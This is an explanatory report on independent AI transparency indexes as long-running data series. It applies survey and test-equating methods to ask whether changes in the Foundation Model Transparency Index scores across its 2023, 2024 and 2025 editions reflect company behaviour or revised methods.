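# Independent AI transparency indexes as long-running data series: funding, staffing, changing methods and developer cooperation

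## The three indexes and the question of trends

An AI transparency index is a published set of scores, grades or descriptive entries that rates AI companies or their products against a fixed list of questions. Researchers outside the companies compile it, mostly from documents the companies have made public. The three best-known are the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University with colleagues at other universities; the AI Safety Index, run by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit; and the AI Agent Index, compiled by a group led from the University of Cambridge. The Stanford index was published first, in October 2023. Each index has now appeared more than once, so readers have begun to treat successive rounds as a record of where the industry is heading, as well as using a single round to see which companies disclose what at a given moment.

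### Why outsiders rate AI companies

AI companies already publish a good deal about themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a report on attempts to misuse its systems, including the surveillance of about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, start from that report and ask how disclosure could become more consistent and easier to compare. (Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, which has published its own recommendations on disclosure and is one of Allison-Hope's clients.) A company that writes its own report chooses the topics, the counting rules and the date, so even candid reports from two companies may never cover the same questions, whereas an index ​applies a common list.

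*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also argues for measuring how open companies are about their decisions, such as what data to train on, when to release a model and who may use it. Most measurement in AI consists of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's capabilities or risks and don't cover these decisions. The Stanford team regards information about these decisions as a public good, necessary for corporate governance, for limiting harm to society and for competition. The team says the first edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and to the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress.

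The publishers also want to change what companies do. The Stanford procedure ends with talks to get the companies to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute says in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that competition may reward profits over safety, and that it wants visible, comparable ratings to create reputational pressure to put safety first. The institute is also an advocacy organization that lobbies on AI policy in the United States and Europe.

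An index's goal of improving company transparency can conflict with its goal of tracking it over time. Once every company answers a question well, the question no longer pushes any of them to improve, so the publisher has a reason to make it harder, even though the change makes scores less comparable with those from earlier editions. The Stanford researchers set a higher standard for several questions in the 2025 edition, according to the index's own web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

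### How the three indexes work

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. The Stanford index covers the companies that build them and judges each company on its flagship model. Its basic unit is the indicator, which is one question or criterion on an index's list. For every indicator, the team writes a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. One indicator is whether the developer discloses how much computing went into the model's final training run.

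There are 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover the resources that go into a model (data, labor, computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards and how the company supervises that use. Two team members independently score every company on every indicator and settle their disagreements by discussion. They then send each company a draft, and the company can reply with corrections or new disclosures before the score becomes final.

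The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (companies' written policies for managing severe risks), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathers evidence on each company from public documents and an optional company questionnaire. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain. The indicators organize the evidence but, unlike Stanford's, carry no fixed number of points, so each expert decides how much weight to give each one. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

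An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human input. One example is a program that takes a request for a trip, opens a web browser, compares flights and buys the tickets. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 such products, chosen for their agency (autonomy, complex goals, interaction with an environment, generality), their public or commercial importance, and practical criteria such as whether the public can access them. Seven specialists filled in 45 fields of information on each product, from its origins and design to its safety features, but gave no overall score. The index lists products rather than companies, so one company can appear several times, as OpenAI does with five entries.

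An edition is one published round of an index, with its own cut-off date for evidence. The table lists every edition up to the start of December 2026.

| Index | Publisher | What it rates | Form of result | Editions and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, with researchers at other universities, among them Princeton and MIT | Companies, through their flagship models | Points out of 100 | October 2023: 10 companies<br>May 2024: 14 companies<br>December 2025: 13 companies |
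| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Companies | Letter grades from A+ to F, with a numerical average | Late 2024: 6 companies<br>July 2025: 7 companies<br>December 2025: 8 companies<br>July 2026: 9 companies |
| AI Agent Index | University researchers led from Cambridge | Products | Descriptive entries, no overall score | 2024 edition (published February 2025): 67 products<br>2025 edition (evidence to 31 December 2025, published February 2026): 30 products |

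The July 2026 safety index is the newest edition of any of the three indexes. At the beginning of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still featured it, and the institute's newsletter had announced no later edition. No fourth edition of the Stanford index had come out either.

The indexes appear less regularly than their publishers' descriptions suggest. Wan and colleagues call their index annual, but its second edition came seven months after the first, and its third came nineteen months after that. The institute calls its index biannual and has roughly kept to that schedule, publishing every five to eight months. The companies and products covered have also changed. The institute has added a company with each new edition, while the agent researchers covered fewer than half as many products in their second edition as in their first.

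### What companies disclose and what they do

Transparency concerns what a company tells the public, as distinct from what it does in its safety practice. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the announcement of the latest Stanford edition, defines a company as transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. It also distinguishes transparency from openness, although people in the field often use the two words as synonyms. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. A company can release the weights and still withhold information about its training data, its risk assessments and how customers use the model.

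That definition doesn't require the disclosed practice to be good. The Stanford team gives a developer a point for reporting the carbon emissions from building its model, however large they are. A careful company that publishes nothing about its precautions gets no points for them.

The two kinds of index differ in how they assess the treatment of whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing. The Stanford researchers use a single indicator, whether the developer discloses a policy to protect them. The Future of Life Institute uses three: whether the policy is public, how good its terms are, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The last two matter in cases like Meta's. The institute's July 2026 report describes the quality scores for Meta's policy as reasonable but says that the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

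Public commitments are also distinct from practices. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for its December 2025 edition, compared companies' pledges with their practices. Some of the institute's indicators record public positions, such as whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company can move up or down on such an indicator without changing how it tests or safeguards its models.

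The distinction between safety and transparency is hard to maintain in practice, because outsiders learn about most safety practices only when somebody discloses them. The institute's experts have some evidence that doesn't depend on company disclosure, such as the results of standard safety tests that other researchers have run on the models. For much of the rest, they rely on published documents and the companies' answers to the questionnaire. Ten of the 37 indicators also belong to the information-sharing domain, so every safety grade partly measures transparency.

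The agent researchers face the same limit. The main finding in the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, is that developers share plenty about what their agents can do but withhold evidence about safety. The researchers caution that where Chinese products lack safety documents, the cause may be documentation habits rather than an absence of safety work. If a company stops publishing its test results, its transparency score will fall by the same amount whether or not it has also stopped testing.

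### When two editions make a trend

A snapshot is a set of data that describes one moment and was not designed for comparison with another. A time series consists of measurements of the same thing, taken the same way at successive dates, such as daily counts of the people who pass through one turnstile. An index can start as a snapshot and become a time series, but only if its publishers keep enough of the method fixed.

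The publishers plainly want to report change. Wan and colleagues write that an index's value depends on repeated editions that clarify trends. The Future of Life Institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow how each company's practices develop. The agent researchers, Staufer, Feng and colleagues, are more guarded. They describe the 2025 edition as a snapshot in time in *Further Details*, a question-and-answer page on the index's site, although the site's front page reports that autonomy levels are rising.

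Journalists want change too, since a changed ranking makes a better story. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the July 2026 safety index and listed which companies had risen or fallen in the ranking since the previous edition. Readers can compare a company's old and new policies to check whether it has weakened a pledge, but to interpret a fall in the ranking, they need to know whether the experts, questions and competitors were the same as before.

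Stanford HAI headlined its announcement "Transparency in AI is on the Decline". The average score fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the announcement also mentions that the criteria had changed, so the scores don't by themselves show that developers became less open. Through 2024, a developer could earn a point with any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. For 2025, the researchers required a list of the capabilities that the developer had specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. A company that published the same general description in both years would earn the point in 2024 and lose it in 2025, even though it disclosed just as much.

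The researchers had a sound reason to change the question, since a statement that a language model can generate text helps nobody, and the new question may well be better. But the two answers measure different things, so the difference between them is not by itself evidence that transparency is declining. Some of the drop may still be real, and finding out how much means separating changes in the companies' behavior from the researchers' revisions.

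The first question about these indexes is whether their existing editions can be compared, and on which points. The answer may differ between the three indexes, and between parts of the same index. A company's total score might not be comparable across editions even if its answers to a few unchanged questions are.

The other question is whether the organizations can keep producing editions. A ten-year series needs people to collect data for ten years, and these groups rely on grants, stipends and volunteers. The 2025 Stanford edition took its team a year. The seven experts who graded companies for the July 2026 safety index volunteered. A publisher can keep its method stable and still run out of money after the third edition, or have secure funding but rewrite its questions every year. A team that is short of time may also change how it gathers evidence, which can spoil the comparison with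 earlier years.

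## What measurement theory requires of a trend

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers scores that combine many measures into one number, usually to rank countries. It uses the term "coherence over time" for the rule by which statisticians decide which years of a series readers can compare. The data for every year must rest on the same concepts, definitions and methods, or the publisher must explain the differences so that users can allow for them. A change of method that breaks this rule creates a break in series, after which readers can't compare new figures directly with old ones.

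The rule requires sameness, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. Suppose the researchers behind an index always overlook disclosures on companies' customer help pages, so that every score is five points too low. The levels are wrong in every year, but the differences between years are right. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, explain that the bias in a national survey stays invisible as long as the method is constant. If S is the published score, T the true level and B the bias of the method, then S = T + B, and the change between two editions is

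S₂ − S₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (B₂ − B₁).

If the method stays constant, the second bracket is zero. If the researchers start reading the help pages, the second bracket equals five, and the index shows an improvement that no company made. Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008), in *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, warn that a redesign may also cancel out a real change and leave the published line flat.

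National statistical offices have far more money than any AI index, and they too have had trouble separating real changes from the effects of new methods. In 2005 Statistics Netherlands replaced its in-person crime survey with a mixture of telephone and in-person interviews and a new questionnaire. The estimated number of offenses rose sharply and unexpectedly while the government was trying to reduce crime, and the office had no budget to run the two surveys side by side. In the United States, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) investigated results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of samples of pupils. Reading seemed to have declined among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. Zwick (1992) traces the decline partly to seemingly minor changes in the test, including the order of its contents.

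### Sources of false change

A publisher can change the average score by rewording a question, adding a harder one or dropping one that every company passes, even if no company changes its practices. The usual remedy is to keep a set of core indicators with identical wording in every edition and publish a separate score for them. The scoring notes also have to stay the same, because a stricter reading of the same words has the same effect as a new question.

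Test designers call such shared questions an anchor. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, explains that an anchor is only as good as its resemblance to both full tests. If an index keeps 30 of its 100 questions and all 30 concern how companies release their models, the core score can't show whether companies have become more secretive about training data. Publishers also tend to drop questions that every company already passes, so the core has more room for improvement than the old list had.

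An index's average can change just because companies join or leave. If three companies score 70, 60 and 50, their average is 60. When a fourth joins with a score of 20, the average falls to 50, although the first three disclose exactly what they did before. To remove this composition effect and show whether the same companies changed, the publisher can use a fixed panel, averaging only the companies it scored in every edition under comparison. A fixed panel leaves out newcomers, who may be the companies readers most want to know about. It therefore makes sense to publish the full average too, which describes the market at the time.

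Companies may also leave a panel for reasons connected with their scores. The OECD handbook gives the example of household income, which rich households are less likely to report, and warns that no statistical test can detect such a pattern. If an index drops companies that won't cooperate, and those companies are the least open, the remaining panel will look more open than the industry is.

Rankings are more sensitive to membership than averages, because a company can fall from third place to fifth when two better newcomers enter. Scores that depend on the best and worst performers have a similar weakness. Min-max scoring, for example, divides a company's distance from the lowest performer by the distance between the lowest and the highest. A company that discloses 40 items, in a group that ranges from 20 to 80, scores (40 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.33. If the leader rises to 100, the same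 40 items earn 0.25. When new data change the extremes, the publisher has to recalculate earlier scores to keep the series comparable. An index that gives one point per question avoids this problem, but an expert who grades companies against one another may reintroduce it without noticing.

A new way of gathering information can change scores even when the questions and the companies stay the same. An index team might compile the evidence from public sources one year and have each company prepare its own report the next. Companies know where their documents are and can add facts they never published, so scores would probably rise. In their 2008 paper, van den Brakel and colleagues distinguish changes in how statisticians process data from changes in how they collect it. After a change in processing, statisticians can run the same data through both procedures. After a change in collection,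 they need a parallel run, in which they collect data under the old and new methods at the same time.

Statistics Netherlands did this for its travel survey throughout 1998. Each month it randomly split 14,650 addresses between the two designs, starting with 13,000 under the old one and 1,650 under the new one and gradually reversing the proportions in the second half of the year. The response rate had fallen to about 55% under the old design but passed 70% under the new one, and the office could measure how the redesign affected its travel figures.

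An index team has too few companies to split them into random halves, but it can search public sources for every company and collect the companies' own reports in the same year. It should finish the search before opening the reports, because a researcher who already knows the answer will find the right page more easily. Smith et al. (2024) note in *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* that parallel runs are hard to operate when interviewers have to work with different questionnaires. A small index team scoring companies under two sets of instructions would face the same difficulty.

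Even a parallel run can't separate the effects of several changes made at once. In early 2005 Dutch statisticians compared an old survey about the police, with about 52,500 respondents, and its replacement, with 5,500. The new survey had a different questionnaire, target population and interviewing method, so they could estimate only the combined effect. This was about 10% on satisfaction with police performance, and one of the responsible ministries continued the old survey for another year. An index team that expects to change its questions and its collection method would learn more by changing them in separate editions.

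Without a parallel run, statisticians can estimate the jump from the series before and after the change. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (2010) applies this approach to a Dutch survey on social participation and attitudes to the environment. The approach needs many observations on each side of the break, which an AI index with three or four editions doesn't have.

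Where scores depend on judgment, a change of raters can look like a change in the companies. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, rates democracy in countries around the world and aims to have at least five experts answer each question that calls for judgment. Given the same facts, one expert may answer "somewhat" and another "not really". To make their ratings comparable, V-Dem has experts rate some of the same cases. About 600 experts, some 12%, have rated more than one country over time. Experts on the period before 1900 also rate 20 later years, typically 1900 to 1920, which the modern experts rate too. Newly recruited experts rate a few scattered years from the past, and many experts rate invented cases called anchoring vignettes. A statistical model uses the ratings of shared cases to estimate how strict each expert is and correct for it.

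An AI index could borrow the idea by having new graders regrade a few company files from the previous edition. If they give a C to a file that earned a B, the new panel is stricter, and a lower grade for this year's file doesn't necessarily mean the company got worse. Graders would probably recognize a famous company even with its name removed, so an invented company might work better. But V-Dem has recruited over 5,000 experts, and an index with seven graders could only tell roughly whether the whole panel had become stricter. It couldn't make fine corrections for each grader.

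Changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the raters. A company with 80 points on governance and 40 on risk assessment averages 60 if the two count equally, and 50 if risk assessment counts three times as much. The OECD handbook advises keeping weights fixed to study how something evolves, and changing them over time to define best practice or set priorities. Weights can also change unintentionally. If every question is worth one point, a topic with 40 questions counts four times as much as a topic with ten, so adding questions to a topic raises its weight. The publisher can solve the problem by recalculating the old editions with the new weights, if it has recorded the weights and kept the separate scores.

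The last source of false change is the choice of product. An index that rates a company on its flagship model will usually cover a different model each time, because companies replace their models often. If researchers choose the best-documented model one year and the most popular one the next, the score may fall even though the company's documentation of both models hasn't changed. A fixed selection rule, such as always choosing the most capable model available to the public on the cut-off date, prevents this, but the products will still differ. A model that can browse the web and make purchases raises more questions about safeguards than one that only writes text, so the same documentation effort may earn fewer points.

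*Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) discusses a similar problem in the US Consumer Price Index. Its statisticians eventually replaced the rotary phone in their basket of goods with a mobile phone, because the current price of a rotary phone isn't useful for measuring inflation. They track what consumers pay for the goods of the time. Similarly, a transparency index can track how well companies document whatever they currently sell, as long as readers understand that it isn't tracking one product.

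### Linking old scores to new ones

A publisher that changes its method can measure the effect by linking, which means scoring the same cases under both the old and new methods to relate the two scales. In the invented example below, both first-year scores are based on the same companies and evidence.

| | Old indicators | New indicators |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 42 |
| Second year | not scored | 45 |

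On the new indicators, the group's score rose by 3 points, from 42 in the first year to 45 in the second. The published scores fell by 15 points, from 60 to 45, because the first-year score of 60 used the old indicators, and switching to the new ones lowers it by 18 points. A reader who sees only the published scores will conclude that transparency fell.

The publisher may want to express the second-year result on the old scale, to extend an existing chart. The simplest way is to add back the 18 points, which gives 63. That assumes that a point means the same on both scales. A common alternative, which Moses describes as linear linking, also adjusts for how widely the scores spread:

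old-scale equivalent = 60 + (old spread / new spread) × (new score − 42),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the companies' scores. If the spreads are equal, 45 on the new scale again becomes 63. If the old scores were twice as spread out as the new ones, it becomes 66. Both conversions agree that the group improved, but they disagree about how much. Reporting the rise of 3 points on the new scale avoids the choice.

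Equating is the strictest kind of linking between two versions of a test, and it allows a score from one to replace a score from the other for any purpose. Moses lists six requirements. Both versions must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with the same high reliability. Test-takers must have no reason to prefer one version, and the conversion must be the same for every subgroup and work equally well in both directions. Moses describes these as ideals that real tests rarely meet in full. A revised transparency index will often fail the first requirement, because a publisher who demands a more specific disclosure is measuring something different, and the link then holds only for the group whose scores were used to create it.

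The 18-point adjustment is an average, so it shouldn't be applied to single companies. One company might lose 5 points under the new questions and another 31. Adding 18 to both would make the first company's score 13 points too high and the second's 13 points too low. The publisher has scored each company under the new questions in both years, so it can compare those two scores without a conversion.

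An AI index that scores all its companies under both the old and new methods directly measures the effect of the change on the whole group, apart from scoring errors. Rating only about a dozen companies is therefore less of an obstacle than a similarly small sample would be for an exam board, which uses its sample to work out a conversion for candidates outside it. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* tested equating methods on samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates, with 18% to 40% of the test in common.

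Those errors still matter for a rise as small as 3 points. If disagreements between scorers could move the group average by 2 points either way, the first-year score on the new scale would lie between 40 and 44 and the second-year score between 43 and 47. Under V-Dem's *Methodology*, a difference is distinguishable from measurement error when the two ranges don't overlap. These ranges overlap, so the linked rise would be a plausible but not an established improvement.

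More overlap between the methods makes a link safer. Ho grades what US test designers call bridge studies as bronze, silver and gold. A bronze study puts a few old questions into the new test, a silver study gives both complete tests at the second date, and a gold study gives both tests at both dates. Ho warns that charts of bronze results can misleadingly suggest that moving one line up or down is enough to join it to the other. In the example above, a gold study would add an old-scale score for the second year. If that score were 61, the group would have gained 1 point on the old questions and 3 on the new ones. The publisher could then report both trends, even if it couldn't combine them into one scale.

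### Stable questions or current ones

Publishers could avoid all this work by never changing their questions. The argument for this is that a time series is meant to measure change, and every revision gives readers another explanation for a surprising result. After the reading anomaly, Education Week (1988) quoted an observer as saying that an assessment isn't doing much good if people respond to surprises by looking for other explanations. An AI index has another reason to keep its questions stable, because if its publishers raise the standard and then announce a decline, companies can reply that the publishers caused it.

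The argument for revising questions is that they go stale. Once every company passes a question, it can't measure further progress or distinguish a thorough disclosure from a minimal one. A question can also become less important while its wording stays the same. Suppose an index gives companies a point for disclosing the computing power used in a model's final training run, and developers shift much of their spending to earlier experiments. Companies could keep earning the point while disclosing a shrinking share of the computing power they use. The core score would stay flat as the industry became less open. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022), a paper from the American Institutes for Research, says that NAEP's frameworks must change or go out of date, but that measuring change requires the test to stay the same.

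One solution is to run two series. NAEP has kept a long-term trend assessment that allows direct comparisons back to the early 1970s, alongside a main assessment with updated content. Running both is expensive, and the two series can show different trends. According to a paper from the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, the trend lines don't quite match where they cover the same years.

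Ho prefers to replace a few questions at a time and to judge comparisons within a moving window of four to eight years. If an index replaces 10 different questions out of 100 in each edition, neighboring editions share 90 questions and editions five rounds apart still share 50. Readers can't strictly compare the first edition with the latest, but they can make sound comparisons over shorter periods. Ho would leave the revisions to a standing committee, because panels that meet to write a new framework tend toward ambitious reinvention, partly, in Ho's view, because scholars tend to build a document around what is new in it. University researchers who publish each edition of an index as a paper may feel the same temptation. Gradual replacement seems the best compromise for an index that comes out often, but it can't restore comparability that has already been lost.

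AI indexes have another option that school tests lack. Researchers can score a company's 2023 documents against the 2026 questions if the documents still exist, whereas nobody can give a new reading test to the pupils of 1984. Van den Brakel and colleagues recommend this cheaper remedy when the underlying data stay the same. European statisticians did something similar when they adopted a new classification of industries in 2008 and could reprocess existing survey data. Van den Brakel and colleagues explain that this was still a major operation, because the statisticians needed extra information to place each business under both classifications.

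When researchers re-score an old edition of an AI index on new questions, missing information is likely to bias its scores downward. The original team saved what its own questions required, and companies have since rewritten or deleted web pages, so a gap in the archive may mean that the company disclosed nothing or that nobody saved the page. Companies may also have given the original team information in answer to the old questions, with no reason to volunteer anything on other topics. If researchers count every gap as a failure to disclose, the old edition will score too low and later editions will seem to show progress. Researchers also have to decide whether a company should lose points for a 2023 model because it disclosed nothing about a risk that nobody discussed at the time.

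A team can reduce the problem for future editions by saving every company document it can find on each cut-off date, even if no current question needs it. If a break has already happened, the team can score the new documents on the old questions, because the evidence is still available and the companies can still answer. This requires a second round of scoring on questions the team already considers outdated.

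## What three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has one clear break in its data series. The Stanford team replaced most of the questions for the 2025 edition, and Wan and colleagues do not report scoring developers on the old ones as well. In 2023, the index's founders at Stanford CRFM wrote that it would help people judge whether developers become more or less transparent over time, and that later versions would adjust the indicators as the industry changed.

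The published averages rose within seven months and then fell. This doesn't necessarily mean that the industry opened up and then closed again, because the team changed other things besides its questions, as the table shows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Highest and lowest score | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
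| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 derived from old ones, 55 new |
| Who gathered the evidence | The team | The companies | 7 companies; the team for the other 6 |
| Who chose the model | The team | The companies | Participating companies, in consultation with the team |

### How a company gets its score

The process starts with choosing one flagship model per company. Since 2024 the team has let participating companies choose, advising them to consider the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its effect on society. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) concede that a company could choose its best-documented model instead of its most important one, and that they cannot check whether one has.

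In 2023 the researchers gathered the evidence themselves by searching public sources. In 2024 they asked every company to write a report addressing all 100 indicators, partly because searching can miss documents and adds considerably to the cost of the index. In 2025 they searched again, with help from an AI agent, for companies that wouldn't write a report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists six such companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

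The two team members who score each company agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions in 2023, 85.3% of 1,400 in 2024 and 89.4% of 1,300 in 2025. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who awarded points at random, at the 2025 average rate of 41%, would still agree about 52% of the time (0.41² + 0.59²). A common correction divides the agreement above chance by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

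(0.894 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.78,

where 0 is pure chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same sum gives roughly 0.68 for 2023 and 0.70 for 2024. So the scorers were fairly consistent from the start and somewhat more so in 2025, perhaps because the new indicators spell out more exactly what earns the point.

The 138 disagreements in 2025 come to about 11 per company. Even if the scorers had settled each one by tossing a coin, a company's score would typically have moved by less than two points, and the average for all 13 by about half a point. Random scoring error therefore can't explain a 17-point fall in the average, although it could explain a 2-point fall in one company's score. Agreement within an edition doesn't show whether the scorers' strictness changed between editions, because two scorers who have both become stricter will agree with each other as often as before.

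In 2023 the team gave companies two weeks to respond to their draft scores. In 2024 it spent several weeks exchanging emails and holding video meetings with them. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised scores by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These gains are large compared with the changes in scores between editions.

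The 2025 edition took most of the year to produce. The team designed the new indicators from January to March, outside reviewers commented on them in March and April, and the team contacted companies in late April. The reports were prepared in May and June. The team scored them in July and August, companies responded in August and September, and the team spent the rest of the year finalizing scores and writing the paper. Companies had chosen their flagship models as of May, so the models were at least half a year old when the edition was published in December. The 2024 edition, which reused the old indicators, took about six months.

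Each indicator is worth one point or none, so some changes in how much a company discloses don't affect its score. In 2024 AI21 disclosed that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips of one type and 2,048 Google chips of another. In 2025 it said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. Wan and colleagues give this as an example of a less precise disclosure that didn't change the score. In the earlier editions, Bommasani and colleagues usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point, and they suggested that future editions might round down.

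### The rise in 2024

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators and the same thresholds as the first, which makes the rise from 37 to 58 easier to interpret than the later fall. Eight developers appeared in both editions, and their scores rose by 19 points on average. (One of the eight is a loose match. In 2023 the team scored Hugging Face together with the BigScience project for one model, and in 2024 together with BigCode and the company ServiceNow for another.)

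The team scored the same model twice for three of the eight companies. Meta gained 6 points for Llama 2, OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4, and AI21 gained 50 for Jurassic-2. The models and questions were unchanged, so the gains came from what the companies had since published and from the switch to company-written reports. OpenAI gained its point by clarifying information about detecting machine-generated content. AI21 released its first model card (a standard document describing a model) for Jurassic-2 while the team was preparing the later edition.

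Bommasani and colleagues counted an average of 16.6 indicators per company on which the 14 companies disclosed something new during the process. These disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score. Without them the average would have been about 44, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The remaining 7 points could reflect earlier improvements, documents that the 2023 search missed, or the change in which companies were assessed.

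The 14-point rise seems to be more than an effect of the new collection method, because the information did become public. Writer, a US company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed that training its model had emitted 207 tons of carbon dioxide, which nobody outside the company could have looked up a year earlier. But the rise is weaker evidence about the companies' habits, since they published these facts when a university team sent them a form. Some of the points also came from developers reporting that they did not use a practice. Scores on data labor, which covers the people paid to write or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no such labor from outside their own organizations. Among the other eleven developers, the figure was 36%.

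Despite the higher scores, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the same paper that transparency had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon.

### Where the 17 points went

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them appear in all three. Their scores below come from the two papers, but some of the earlier ones are calculated from the changes the papers report. An asterisk marks a company whose 2025 report the team wrote.

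| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic* | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral* | | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | | 56 | 72 | +16 |

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for both Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The higher scores are correct, because they bring the 13 companies' total to 529 and the average to 40.69, which matches the average in the paper. The lower scores would give an average of 40.23. They may be left over from an earlier draft, which might also explain why the average is 40 in the paper's abstract and the announcement from Stanford University (2025), but 41 on the results page from Stanford CRFM. The paper also gives two figures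 for Meta's fall since 2024, 29 points and 23. The correct figure is 29; Meta's score fell by 23 points between 2023 and 2025.

Wan and colleagues compare the nine companies scored in both years one by one but don't print an average for them. It works out at 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of 6.1 points. The average for all companies fell by 17.2 points, and the other 11.1 points of that fall came from changes in which companies were scored. Five developers left after 2024: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the BigCode group, which was the top scorer with 85. They averaged 62.6 and raised the 2024 average by 2.6 points. Four companies joined in 2025: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and Midjourney and xAI with 14 each. They averaged 21.5 and lowered the 2025 average by 8.5 points.

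| Group | 2023 mean | 2024 mean | 2025 mean | 2024 median | 2025 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | 57 | 35 |
| Nine scored in 2024 and 2025 | | 55.3 | 49.2 | 55 | 41 |
| Seven that wrote their own report both times | | 56.0 | 54.1 | 56 | 41 |
| Six scored in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | 50 | 40 |

A 2025 survey of the industry would have been of little use without newcomers like DeepSeek and xAI, and the 2025 average of 41 probably describes the industry more fairly than the 2024 average of 58 did. In 2024 the team scored only companies that had agreed to write a report, and those were presumably more open than the ones that declined. So some of the decline between the two published averages comes from correcting a 2024 figure that was too high.

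Of the nine repeat companies, Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports written by the index team scored about half as high on average as companies' own. Without those two, the fall in the mean almost disappears, with the other seven going from 56.0 to 54.1. This is only slightly reassuring, because IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the remaining five lost an average of 12. If IBM is also left out, the mean for the other six fell by about 7 points.

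The median score of the seven companies fell from 56 to 41. This 15-point drop overstates the decline for a typical company because it compares Writer, the middle company in 2024, with Google, the middle company in 2025. The median change among the seven was Google's loss of 6 points, and the median change for all nine repeat companies was also −6. Of those nine, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI lost many points, IBM and Writer gained many, and the others lost a few.

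The six companies in all three editions averaged about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. AI21 and Amazon account for 79 of the 108 points the group gained in 2024, so the rise was as uneven as the later fall. The 2025 average is still higher than the 2023 one, but that is weak evidence that the companies have become more open. In 2023 the researchers had to find every disclosure themselves, whereas in 2025 five of the six companies wrote their own reports and could add facts that no search would have found.

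By the same reasoning, Meta and OpenAI look worse than their scores suggest. Both wrote their own reports in 2025, an advantage they hadn't had in 2023, yet Meta scored 23 points lower and OpenAI 13 points lower. Among the six, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to fifth.

### What the new questions did

All these comparisons reflect both the companies' behavior and the new indicators, so neither the nine-company fall of 6 points nor the 17-point fall can be taken as a measure of declining transparency. For example, if the 2025 questions are 10 points harder for a typical company, the nine companies became more open, but if the questions are easier than the earlier ones, the nine became less open by more than 6 points.

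Wan and colleagues say one of their aims is to raise the bar, and several changes clearly do. To earn a point for an evaluation that outsiders can reproduce, a company must now publish the code and prompts; the earlier standard was unclear. Some of the 55 new indicators cover information that companies rarely publish. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on, which matters because a model may have already seen the answers.

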